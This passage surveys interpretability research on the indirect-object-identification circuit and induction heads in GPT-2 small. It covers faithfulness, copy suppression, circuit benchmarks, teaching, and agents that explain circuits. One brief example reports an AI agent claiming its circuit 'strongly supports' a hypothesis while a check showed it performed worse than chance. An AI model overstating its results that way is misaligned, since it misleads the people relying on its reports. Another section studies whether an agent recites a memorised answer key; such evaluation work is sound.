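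For IOI, replacing outputs with zero also tests how the model predicts that a name should come next. Replacing them with their average over similar sentences holds that fixed and tests only how the model picks the name. The results also depend on which sentences are averaged. In an early version, the IOI team used ordinary IOI sentences, which all repeat a name, and the induction and duplicate token heads seemed to have little effect.

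The size of the circuit also depends on the researcher's choices. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) counted how many connections an automatic method needed to reach different levels of faithfulness on IOI.

| Faithfulness required | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
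| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

In the standard model, explaining 95% of the behaviour instead of 85% took 16 times as many connections. A small circuit can thus explain most of the behaviour while the rest is spread across much of the network. This isn't true of every model that can do the task, since the rest was spread less widely in the second model, which was trained for robustness.

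### Sentences in which both names are repeated

The usual three-step summary of IOI (list the names, discard any that repeat, output the rest) leaves no name to output if both names occur twice. The original researchers found that GPT-2 small makes more errors on such sentences but still gets most of them right.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested both the model and the circuit on such sentences in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They inserted "Mary was happy" before the clause in which John hands over the drink, so each name occurs twice. In a harder version, they also inserted "Mary sat on a bench", which makes "Mary" the more frequent name. The table gives the average logit difference between the right name and the wrong one.

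| Sentence | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| only "John" repeated | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" three times, "John" twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

When each name occurs twice, the full model gets worse, as the original explanation predicts, but its logit difference of 2.12 still makes "Mary" about eight times as likely as "John". The circuit barely gets worse, although the procedure it is supposed to use should fail here.

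Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way researchers test it. The circuit includes paths to the duplicate token heads from the second "John" but not from the second "Mary". The test replaces everything outside the circuit with averages, which hides the repetition of "Mary" and in effect marks "John" as the name to avoid. S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but gives "John" more than twice as much as "Mary" in the isolated circuit.

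The researchers then looked for circuits that match the full model on the new sentences. The circuits they found needed the same 26 heads, plus ten extra connections for each additional "Mary", and reproduced a little over three quarters of the model's logit difference. The heads' roles therefore carry over well to these sentences, and the main error is in the three-step summary.

How the model chooses between two repeated names is only partly clear. Two of the S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, strongly favour the second "John" even in the full model. When each name occurred twice, the model's logit difference was about 2.8 if the sentence introduced "Mary" first and 1.2 if it introduced "John" first. Previous-token head 2.2 attends more to whichever name came first, so it may contribute to the choice.

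A small experiment posted online in August 2026 repeated the name less conspicuously. It compared sentences like "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to" with control versions that named a different park, such as Cedar Park. Across 128 pairs, the extra "Mary" lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average. The model preferred the right name in 94.5% of cases, compared with 95.4% for the control versions.

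The duplicate token heads detected the repetition: at the "Mary" in the park's name, they gave more than half of their attention to the first "Mary". The S-inhibition heads still mostly attended to the second "John", although two shifted noticeably towards the park. Detecting a repeated name is therefore not enough to suppress it. The experiment didn't patch any activations, so it doesn't show why the S-inhibition heads attend to "John" rather than "Mary". The effect may be smaller than in Nainani and colleagues' sentences because "Mary" is part of a place name here, but nobody has tested that.

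### Why some heads lower the right answer

The negative name movers, which lower the correct name's score, were among the oddest findings in the IOI paper. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained what one of them, head 10.7, does across ordinary web text. In "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes the right answer, "war", more likely.

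In IOI, the name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so head 10.7 lowers its score. Lowering the score of a repeated word usually helps the model, but here the repeated word is correct, so the model assigns the right answer a lower probability. This fits the original guess that negative heads protect against overconfidence and adds a mechanism that applies outside IOI.

The evidence comes from both behaviour and weights. McDougall and colleagues sampled cases where the head helped most, and 80% were examples of copy suppression. For about 85% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the weights show that when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. To measure how much of the head's work this explains, they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and calculated

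share explained = 1 − *D*(only copy suppression kept) / *D*(head removed)

where *D* is how far the model's predictions move from normal, measured by KL divergence. The result was 76.9%. The explanation doesn't say exactly when the head acts or how strongly, and nearly a quarter of its effect remains unexplained.

Copy suppression also explains part of the surprising behaviour of backup heads. When nothing predicts "Mary", there is nothing to suppress. Suppose head 10.7 normally contributes −2 to the logit difference, but only −0.5 after an experimenter removes the name movers. It still favours the wrong name, but the change offsets 1.5 of the loss from removing them. Two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the compensation in this way. Other heads compensate by starting to support "Mary".

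Models can develop ways to compensate for missing heads without dropout, which was originally suggested as a possible source of backup heads. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in models trained without dropout, and Singh and colleagues' redundant induction heads also formed without it. Dropout may still encourage backups.

### The same kinds of heads in other models and tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provides some of the best support for the IOI account. They reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 medium, which is about three times the size of GPT-2 small, and found all the main types of head. The biggest difference was the negative head. In GPT-2 medium, it attends to the second "John" instead of "Mary", so lowering the score of the name it attends to helps the model. It had a larger direct effect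 on the answer than any other head.

Merullo and colleagues then tried a task with no obvious grammatical connection to IOI. The prompt describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The two circuits shared 25 of their 32 most important heads (78%). Both detect a repeated word and use it to guide the heads that copy an answer, steering them away from the repeated name in IOI and towards the right object in the colour task.

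GPT-2 medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, although it always chose one of the three colours in the question. The S-inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all three colours. When the researchers adjusted four heads so that this part of the circuit worked more as it does in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads responded as the IOI account predicts. This is stronger evidence than the overlap alone, because the size of an overlap depends on the threshold researchers set for counting a head as important.

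Some pairs of tasks share much less. Merullo and colleagues saw essentially no overlap between IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small, although the published circuits both include induction heads 5.5 and 6.9.

The types of head in the standard account also persist over training, although the individual heads of each type can change. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* followed IOI in Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance on the task stayed stable. The expected heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect at each stage of the circuit, and the heads that write the final answer accounted for more than 70% at theirs.

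The circuits differed slightly. The 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate token heads in its circuit, though larger ones did. Copy suppression heads helped the Pythia models by making the wrong name less likely, much as the negative head does in GPT-2 medium. All the models came from one family and the tasks were simple, so more complex behaviour might vary more. But for a student, the lasting lesson is that models tend to develop name movers, since head 9.6's role as one is specific to a single finished model.

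*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) examined five copies of GPT-2 small trained from different random starting points, an experiment proposed in Nanda's 2022 list of problems. It measured how much of the behaviour a set of heads accounts for. Three heads were needed to pass 0.9 in OpenAI's original model, and two were enough in each of the five copies. The copies agree with one another better than with the original, which suggests that the difference comes from the way OpenAI trained its model and not from chance. These counts are far below the IOI paper's 26 because they cover the smallest sufficient set of heads, whereas the 26 were meant to include every head with a role.

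### Which corrections have reached courses

University courses now teach several of these corrections. The Bau Lab course covers concept induction, the Tel Aviv course covers how induction heads form, and both include research on whether circuits are faithful.

The ARENA bootcamp's exercises on function vectors are optional in the version BlueDot lists, so a student may finish the required work without encountering the main rival explanation for few-shot learning. The IOI exercises still use the 2022 account as their reference point, though students who follow Nanda's 2024 reading list will find later work on negative and backup heads.

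Textbooks still give the 2022 research on induction heads a central place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) teaches that these heads appear suddenly during training. It also warns that ablating a head in a finished model shows only that the model needs the head, not that the head's formation caused the ability to learn from context. It bases that stronger claim on the experiment in which a change to the architecture let one-layer models learn from context.

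The causal scrubbing results and the experiment with park names appeared in online discussions, so they are probably the least likely to reach students. But the correction about repeated names would be easy to teach. A student can add "Mary was happy" to the sentence patterns in the IOI notebook, predict the result from the three-step summary, and see that the model usually gets the answer right anyway.

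## The same tasks as benchmarks for new methods

Anyone who invents a new way to find or explain circuits has to test it on a case with a known answer, and they usually start with indirect object identification (IOI). Each paper that does this gives newcomers another reason to learn the task, because the paper's results are hard to follow without it.

### Published circuits as an answer key

ACDC, the automatic search method from 2023, set the pattern of testing new methods on known circuits. Conmy and colleagues divided circuit research into three steps: choosing a behaviour, with prompts and a measure; deciding how finely to divide the model; and patching activations until only the important parts remain. ACDC automates the third step. To check its results, they needed circuits already worked out by hand. They used IOI, greater-than, docstrings and two tiny transformers built from known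 programs. They also used induction, but measured only how closely each circuit's predictions matched the model's.

For the other five tasks, each connection in the model was classified by whether it was in the published circuit. A good method finds most of the circuit's connections and includes few others. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections, and the published IOI circuit uses 1,041 of them. Suppose a method selects 500 connections and 400 of them are in the circuit. It has found 38% of the circuit (400 of 1,041) and wrongly included 0.3% of the other connections (100 of 30,959). Conmy and colleagues repeated this calculation at many thresholds. ACDC scored higher than two older methods on IOI, greater-than and one of the tiny transformers, but not on the other two tasks.

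Conmy and colleagues acknowledged that this answer key isn't fully reliable, because people made it by hand and it probably includes some unnecessary connections and omits some important ones. A method that found a real component the original researchers had missed would be marked wrong for it. Still, the key exposed at least one real weakness. When ACDC searched for components that raise the logit difference, it missed IOI's negative name movers because those heads lower it.

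Some of the researchers who had described these circuits also helped develop the first method tested against them. Arthur Conmy had co-written the IOI paper, another of the method's developers had co-discovered the docstring circuit, and Redwood supported the work through REMIX. They probably chose these circuits as tests because they knew them well.

### Models that contain a known circuit

Researchers can get a more reliable answer key by choosing the circuit first and then training a model to use it. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) did this for 86 small transformers. An earlier tool, Tracr, could convert a program into a transformer, but most of the resulting weights are zero, so a method that works on such a model may not work on an ordinary one.

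InterpBench's training method makes the same change to the algorithm and the transformer, then adjusts the transformer's weights until both give the same answer. For example, if one step of the algorithm records where a repeated name first appeared, the method replaces that step's value with its value from another input, and does the same to the attention head assigned to the step. An earlier version of the method did not constrain the unassigned parts of the transformer, so they could help compute the answer. The new version also swaps activations in those parts and penalises any effect on the answer.

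Of the 86 algorithms, 85 are small programs, such as one that computes the share of characters so far that are "x". The other is IOI, the only one that comes from research on a naturally trained model. The transformer for IOI has six layers with four heads each. Its circuit first detects the repeated name, then passes it on as the name to avoid, and finally raises the scores of the other names. It has no induction heads, backup heads or negative heads. The answer key is correct for this model, but finding such a simple circuit is easier than finding the one in GPT-2 small.

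The larger set of tests helped researchers compare methods. On 16 of the program-based models, ACDC clearly beat one of its older rivals, a result that had been much less certain in the 2023 tests. EAP-IG, a faster method that estimates the effect of patching instead of patching every connection, was a strong competitor to ACDC.

### Grading sparse autoencoders on IOI

Sparse autoencoders are harder to evaluate because nobody has a list of the features a language model uses. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) made such a list for IOI, which they chose because researchers had already studied it thoroughly. They described each sentence by three attributes: the right name, the repeated name, and which of the two came first.

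They then computed a vector for each value of each attribute. The vector for "the right name is John" is a head's average output on sentences where that is true, minus its average output on all sentences. Any single output is then roughly

output ≈ overall average + *v*(right name) + *v*(repeated name) + *v*(order)

To change the correct name from John to Mary, the researchers subtract *v*(John) and add *v*(Mary). The edit succeeds if the model then makes the same prediction as it does with the heads' real outputs from the sentence about Mary. Swapping one of a sparse autoencoder's features for another has to produce the same result.

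Standard autoencoders trained on IOI sentences reproduced the heads' outputs well but were much worse at these edits than the hand-made vectors, though two newer designs came close. Standard autoencoders trained on general web text did worse at both reproducing outputs and making edits, which matters because most uses of autoencoders involve general text.

The test also depends on the 2022 account of IOI, which supplied the three attributes and the groups of heads to edit. Makelov and colleagues tried other attributes and found none that worked better. They allowed for autoencoders that divide up the information differently, but acknowledged that imposing the attributes was a central limitation. IOI is an unusually convenient case because each attribute takes one of a fixed set of values rather than varying by degree.

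### Two familiar tasks and two new ones

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a broader benchmark, tries to limit the field's dependence on familiar tasks. It includes IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and adds multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects and about school science because those were less studied. It warns that reusing the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions", meaning that methods improve on a few kinds of prompt but not in general. Its hidden IOI test set therefore uses names and objects that don't appear in the public one.

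MIB doesn't compare circuits in GPT-2 small with the published 26 heads. It measures faithfulness as

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(nothing))

where *m* is a logit difference and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1. The benchmark calculates *f* for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and combines the distances from 1 into one number. Zero is the best possible result.

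| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| EAP, a one-step estimate of patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, several steps between inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| EAP-IG, several steps between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Learning which connections to keep | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

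On IOI in GPT-2 small, the five serious methods are nearly tied, with exact patching slightly ahead. In Qwen-2.5, a newer model with 500 million parameters, exact patching does far worse than the others on the same task. A researcher who tested only GPT-2 small could easily pick the wrong method. Part of the gap may arise because exact patching is so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. But the results suggest that changing the model can matter as much as changing the task.

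GPT-2 small is also too weak for most of the benchmark, scoring 92% on IOI but no more than 9% on any other task. Testing a method on the newer tasks takes a more capable model and usually more computing power, which probably helps keep IOI in use.

MIB was less favourable to sparse autoencoders than the IOI study. A separate part of the benchmark tested how well methods could locate a particular piece of information, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question. On the colour questions, interventions on autoencoder features in Gemma 2 had the expected effect 76% of the time on average, compared with 89% for interventions on selected dimensions of the ordinary activations and 95% for a method that learned its features from labelled examples. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different models, autoencoders and measures, but the good results on IOI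 may not carry over to other tasks.

MIB has since become the basis of a community contest. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes the entries, and the leaderboard remains open for more.

### Why new papers keep using IOI

Researchers test new methods on the same tasks partly to compare them with earlier work. *IBCircuit* (2026), for example, tests its new discovery method on IOI and greater-than, explicitly to allow a fair comparison. *S^3martCirc* (2026) takes both of its tasks from earlier research, and one is IOI. *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses IOI, a harder version of IOI and greater-than. These choices are sensible for each paper, but together they keep the set of tasks small.

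Another reason is that most discovery methods need every prompt to have an altered partner, such as the same sentence with a different name repeated. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) argues that circuit discovery has been largely confined to the standard tasks because such pairs are difficult to write. The paper's software library helps users turn their own data into pairs. Even so, the library's introductory example uses IOI, and Seth and colleagues had validated seven of its 13 discovery methods only on IOI in GPT-2.

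Papers that use the same task may measure different things. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) removes every IOI sentence that GPT-2 small gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether circuits explain a model's errors, so its test sample includes 884 IOI sentences that the model got wrong and 10,000 that it got right.

In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, IOI is no longer a language task at all. The training data has only six names and 60 possible sequences, with no ordinary words. A one-layer model with one head can't choose between the two names in a sequence. In the two-head model, which can, one head's output mostly adds the two names, and the other's mostly subtracts the wrong name from the right one:

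(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right

The real heads do this only approximately. The result is a neat example of how two simple heads can combine, but it provides little evidence about how GPT-2 handles sentences.

IOI is still not fully understood, despite its heavy use. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, call it the canonical interpretability benchmark for GPT-2 small. They tested the model on 300 sentences in which someone hands over one of eight objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with "the keys" (93.3%) but on only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). Across five random samples of sentences, the failure rate for "the keys" ranged from 75% to 93.3%.

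Removing a sparse autoencoder feature labelled "cryptographic keys" didn't help, even though the feature was about 56 times as active on failed sentences as on successful ones. Accuracy on the "keys" sentences fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. In four of the five samples, a different feature was the strongest predictor of failure.

The model may be failing because it writes "the" after "to", as in the natural phrase "the keys to the car", rather than because it confuses the two names. Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, whereas the original test only compared the two names' scores. Such failures would also help to explain why the model's overall accuracy was only 79.7%, compared with 99.3% in the original test.

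### Language models that know the answer

A published answer key causes another problem if the system being tested has already read it. Haklay and colleagues had this problem in March 2026 with their research agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1. The six published circuits the agent had to explain were IOI in two models, greater-than, acronyms, coloured objects and entity tracking. Their version of the GPT-2 IOI circuit had 18 heads because it left out the eight backup name movers.

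The agent worked on one component at a time. It could look at attention patterns, patch activations and use the logit lens to see which words a component made more likely. In each round, it read the latest results, proposed several explanations and requested experiments to choose between them. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components that seemed to do the same job, and OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the explanations to the published ones.

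The agent's explanations agreed fairly well with the experts', though usually not perfectly. A simpler system, in which Claude read a fixed set of results once and couldn't request more, did about as well. The agent often tested its ideas on new kinds of sentence, such as ones with companies in place of people, but the scoring gave no credit for this, so the similar scores don't show that the extra experiments were useless.

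The researchers then asked Claude to describe the IOI circuit from memory, without experiments or web access. Its printed answer put 16 of the 18 heads in the right classes, but omitted the two negative name movers and wrongly added heads 1.4 and 2.2 to the duplicate token class. GPT-5, the judge, also described parts of the circuit correctly but made more mistakes, such as labeling two duplicate token heads as previous-token heads and crediting the research to Anthropic. It mentioned TransformerLens tutorials as a source of replications, so its training data probably included references to teaching material, though a model's account of where it learned something is weak evidence.

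Claude could recite most of the IOI circuit, but this knowledge was easy to miss. It never said during the analysis that it recognised IOI, most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms, and its answers weren't perfect. On entity tracking, it said it didn't know the published result, but it still guessed a broadly similar mechanism from one example. High agreement with a paper can therefore come from memory or a good guess as well as from experiments.

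### What the noise experiment can show

To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of its IOI experiments. They shuffled the numbers in each result and mixed them with the originals:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

At α = 0, Claude was given the true results, and at α = 1 only shuffled ones. Accuracy barely changed up to about α = 0.7 and then fell sharply. If Claude had been reciting the paper, it should have done well even at α = 1, so it must have been using the results it was given.

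The stable accuracy at lower noise levels is harder to interpret. Memory could have helped Claude to fill in what the noise obscured, but the true pattern may also have remained visible. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to one of 15 positions and divides the rest evenly. If each prompt has its own random shuffle, then at α = 0.7 the average attention to the true position is still

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × (1/15) ≈ 0.29

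while every other position averages about 0.05. Anyone who compared several prompts could still find the right position without knowing the paper. The experiment therefore rules out pure recitation but can't measure how much memory helped. A more direct test would be to give Claude clear results from a different head and see whether it followed them or the published account.

### When the published explanation is wrong or incomplete

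The agent sometimes disagreed with the published explanations for good reason. For example, head 2.6 in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model was labelled a previous-token head, but it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of ordinary texts. Haklay and colleagues checked it because the agent's experiments on IOI didn't consistently support the label. The label might still be reasonable for IOI sentences, where the head could behave more consistently, but an agent that correctly described the head's general behaviour could lose marks.

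The entity-tracking circuit had a similar problem. The published account describes 40 of its heads as fetching the right object. One of these heads attended most to the right object in 90% of 500 examples, but another did so in only 2%.

Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a score that doesn't depend on published explanations. They swapped the weights of two heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The change should be small if the heads do the same job, so a grouping scores higher when it puts interchangeable heads together. The experts' groups for IOI scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. This supports the published grouping, although a grouping can be right even if the description of what each group does is wrong.

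*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 84 of InterpBench's program-based circuits, leaving out IOI because an agent might remember the answer. The best model identified the general role of 79% of components, and another worked out the overall task for 83% of circuits. The stronger models usually proposed sensible explanations, and more of their failures came from poor tests or code that didn't run.

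### The value and cost of a shared test

A shared test is useful mainly because it makes results comparable. A new method that can't find IOI's name movers probably has a bug or a basic weakness, which a researcher can discover with little effort. Such tests matter for AI agents too. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) includes an IOI replication in which an agent wrote that its circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis, but an automatic check showed that the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance, which is worse than chance.

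There is some evidence that a method's success on IOI doesn't always carry over to other tasks and models. Exact patching performed best on IOI in GPT-2 small but did badly elsewhere. However, both versions of EAP-IG did well on most of MIB's tasks and models, so reliance on IOI hasn't prevented researchers from developing methods that work more widely.

The tests cover some kinds of circuit better than others. A method could be poor at analysing MLP layers and still score well on IOI and docstrings, whose published circuits contain only attention heads. The newer tasks only partly solve this. They have no published circuit, so researchers can use them to check whether a set of components reproduces the model's behaviour, but not whether an explanation of those components is right.

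For now, the best approach is to use IOI as a first check, then test the method on another model, an unfamiliar task and a model with a built-in circuit. IOI is no longer a fair test for AI agents that explain circuits, unless researchers can separate what the agent discovers from what it remembers.

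## Whether the small set of examples shapes what new researchers expect

Induction heads and indirect object identification (IOI) serve as first lessons, practice problems and tests for new methods, so they might affect how newcomers picture the inside of a language model. People who learn from these two circuits may come to expect that a few attention heads with nameable jobs carry out an unfamiliar behaviour, and that together the heads follow a rule a person could have written. They may also expect templated prompts with one-token answers to be enough to test the explanation.

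To show that the two circuits cause these expectations, we would need evidence that newcomers would expect something different if they had started with other examples, not just that they hold the expectations. To do harm, the expectations would also have to be wrong about many behaviours that matter.

The table splits the hypothesis into parts because new researchers would learn slightly different things from the two circuits. The exceptions come from research described in earlier sections.

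| Expectation | Circuit more likely to teach it | An exception |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few components matter | induction | matching 95% of GPT-2 small's behaviour on IOI took 16,000 connections |
| Attention heads do the work | both | MLP layers make the comparison in greater-than |
| Each head has one job | both | head 1.4 in the docstring model has at least two |
| The model follows a rule a person could write | both, especially IOI | GPT-2 small usually picks the right name even when both names repeat |
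| One sentence pattern is enough to test an explanation | IOI | the greater-than circuit recovered 98.8% of performance on one rewording but 67.8% on a list of numbers |
| The answer is one token with one natural rival | IOI | a war that began in 1732 has 67 possible end years |
| Other models use the same mechanism | induction | a one-layer model can do a simplified IOI task with two heads |

Learners who stop after induction heads should be more likely to expect very small circuits than those who go on to IOI, because the IOI circuit has 26 heads and still doesn't explain all of the behaviour.

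### Arguments that the examples mislead

A researcher who had helped the IOI team respond to its peer reviewers later wrote a mostly favourable review of the work online. The researcher suggested that the field's founding studies, by using algorithmic tasks, may have contributed to a neglect of loose heuristics, memorised text and simple statistics about which words follow which. Wang and colleagues themselves suspected that most of a model's behaviour is of this kind. The researcher's comment is an informed opinion about the whole field, but it came without a count of papers or evidence about beginners.

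The same reviewer worried about the percentages that researchers use to describe a circuit's success. Suppose random guessing gives a loss of 10 nats, the full model has a loss of 2.1, and the explained part of the model has a loss of 2.6. The share of performance recovered is

(10 − 2.6) / (10 − 2.1) ≈ 94%

But a model 100 or 1,000 times smaller might also reach a loss of 2.6, in which case the missing 6% could include everything the larger model can do and the smaller one can't. A student who learns from IOI that 87% is a good score might not think to ask what the rest contains.

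Something similar happens with sparse autoencoders. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, describes an experiment in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million features. The loss rose to the level of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

A harsher criticism is that researchers cherry-picked the tasks. One critic gave GPT-2 small a passage in which Alice tells Bob that Charlie has a birthday and that Charlie would like some roller skates. Bob then gives the skates to someone, whom the model has to name. Bob and Charlie are each named twice, so discarding repeated names leaves "Alice", but GPT-2 small correctly answers "Charlie". The task that researchers explained is therefore narrower than its name suggests. However, one example can't show which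 components produced the answer, and some of the IOI heads may have helped.

The critic also pointed out that a person can easily guess how a model might do IOI, or repeat text, before running any experiments, so both tasks are poor practice for the problems where interpretability is most needed. Engineers use neural networks for jobs where nobody can write down a good procedure, so a dangerous failure in an advanced system probably won't have an obvious mechanism either. A student who has only tested guesses that turned out roughly right hasn't practised coming up with a guess, which is harder.

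The complaint that researchers didn't explain how they chose their tasks is less fair to IOI. The researchers who found the IOI circuit openly called their approach "streetlight interpretability" and gave their reasons. But their choice of task still affects a student who sees only the solved case.

A Redwood researcher instead questioned whether studying IOI in GPT-2 is much more interesting than studying a new model trained only on IOI. The researcher had skimmed between 10,000 and 100,000 passages of web text, and sentences that fit the exact IOI pattern seemed to be a marginal part of it, so predicting them well would do little to lower GPT-2's training loss.

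In the same discussion, Olah said he might even prefer the small model. A real language model probably stores many features and circuits on top of one another, so researchers who look at only one kind of sentence may miss what the same components do in other text. In a model that has learned only one task, they can study everything it was trained to do, though they still have to work out what they can learn from it about real models.

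Olah had run into this problem in the early days of Anthropic, when he looked at how language models do arithmetic. Looking only at arithmetic expressions, he found interesting patterns and could begin to explain them. But his explanation failed on ordinary training text, where the components he thought he understood were often mainly doing other things. He described the investigation as very casual, so it suggests a risk but doesn't show how common the problem is. The risk applies to IOI because students usually study the circuit on only a few sentence patterns.

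Training a model on IOI alone also has a drawback, because the mechanism depends on the model's design. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* covers a small two-layer model with one head per layer, as well as the one-layer version. One experiment tested how the second head uses the first by removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries, values and keys in turn. Accuracy fell by about 100%, 93% and 27%, respectively.

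In the induction circuit, by contrast, the earlier head's output feeds into the later head's keys. A student who expected the same here would have picked the least important of the three routes. The paper also suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated than a task requires because those models learn many tasks at once. If so, a model trained only on IOI would make circuits look even simpler to newcomers than GPT-2 does.

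Some researchers outside the group that produced these circuits have similar concerns. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, urged the field to analyse problems that matter instead of choosing only toy problems to illustrate its methods. He worried that researchers were hoping someone else would apply the methods to something more important. He was suggesting how to win over sceptical colleagues, and he objected to studying only toy problems, so his advice counts only indirectly against using them in a first course.

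### What people have misread

The closest thing to evidence about learners is *Some common confusion about induction heads*, an online post by someone who had done interpretability research at Redwood for six months. The writer had talked to many people who wrongly believed researchers had worked out the mechanism of induction heads in large language models.

The post traces this mistake to two meanings of "induction head". In the first Anthropic paper, the term is associated with a mechanism in a two-layer model. In the second, it means any head that passes a test on repeated random tokens, however the head works. Introductions often explain the mechanism from the first paper and then say that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, a claim about heads as the second paper defines them. A reader can easily conclude that the simple mechanism explains in-context learning in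 a model with billions of parameters.

The test is also weak evidence of what a head does with ordinary text. Random tokens remove almost every useful pattern except repetition, so a head that normally does something more complicated might fall back on induction. In GPT-2 small, two of the IOI circuit's name movers (9.6 and 9.9) and two of its induction heads (5.5 and 6.9) rank in the top 10% on both parts of the test, despite their different roles in the circuit. Participants in Redwood's REMIX programme also found heads in the same model that depended heavily on distant context but scored low on induction.

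Olah agreed that the two-layer example was "not a representative example of induction heads", since his team had picked it as the simplest case of heads working together. But he thought most induction heads mainly perform induction, based on informally looking at how they behave on many random pieces of text.

Olah also distinguished two ways for a label to be wrong. The first is to misdescribe a neuron that has one function, such as by saying it detects golden retrievers when it detects floppy ears on several breeds of dog. The second is to give a single label to a neuron that has more than one function, such as one that detects both floppy ears and car bonnets. Some corrections to the induction-head account are of the first kind, so they don't count against the expectation that a head has one function.

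Readers also misunderstood the first induction-head paper's account of one-layer models, which it describes in terms of associations between three tokens. One experienced researcher reported that they and at least some other readers had taken this to mean that a list of such associations, read off the weights, fully describes the model. That is false, and a small example shows why. Suppose a model has to predict the last character of each of these strings:

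ACQT, ADQF, BCQF, BDQT

Given any single earlier character, the chance of T is still 50%, so adding up separate associations can't give the answer. A one-layer model with two heads can solve the task because attention to one token takes attention away from others. If the string starts with B, the first head attends to B and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to C or D and writes T for C and F for D. The second head handles the strings that start with B.

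Olah replied that his team hadn't meant that the associations never interact. He had known they compete for attention, but hadn't realised the competition could produce this behaviour. Someone who learns the simple account first could easily make the same mistake, since even specialists did.

These reports show that some people drew overly simple conclusions from the material that courses use. They don't show how common the mistakes are, whether courses or careless summaries caused them, or how long they lasted. They concern the induction-head papers rather than IOI, and at least some of the people were researchers rather than beginners.

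No survey or outcome study appears to have measured what learners expect to find in a circuit they haven't examined. ARENA's published results cover enjoyment, difficulty and confidence, but learners can become more confident about identifying circuits whether or not their expectations are accurate.

Counts of projects are weaker evidence because they record only topics, and researchers can keep the same expectations when they change topic. Nanda's problems about circuits in real models drew heavily on IOI and induction heads, but volunteers reported little finished work on those problems, and none of the projects ARENA's organisers singled out was specifically about either circuit. Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of the tasks in circuit papers or course projects.

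### Reasons to expect little lasting effect

The two circuits came with warnings. In the abstract of the IOI paper, Wang and colleagues mentioned "remaining gaps in our understanding", and elsewhere they said the task was probably unrepresentative. Students who learn from a notebook may never read these warnings, but readers of the original work are unlikely to miss them.

The IOI circuit may also encourage new researchers to expect surprises, because few people would predict its backup heads or negative heads from the three-step summary.

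Learners can find more surprises by changing the model. *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, a suggested research problem, describes GPT-Neo as the same size as GPT-2 small but doing IOI "via composition of MLPs". A commenter hadn't expected GPT-Neo to have backup heads, because it was trained without dropout, and proposed that these heads might mainly do something else and only happen to help with IOI. The problem's description of GPT-Neo is one line rather than a worked-out circuit, but students could test it with the standard notebook.

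Some other standard exercises contradict the hypothesis more clearly. In modular addition, a small model uses sines and cosines where a person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers understood the model's strategy only in retrospect. Anyone who does this exercise sees a model solve a simple task with a rule they probably wouldn't have written.

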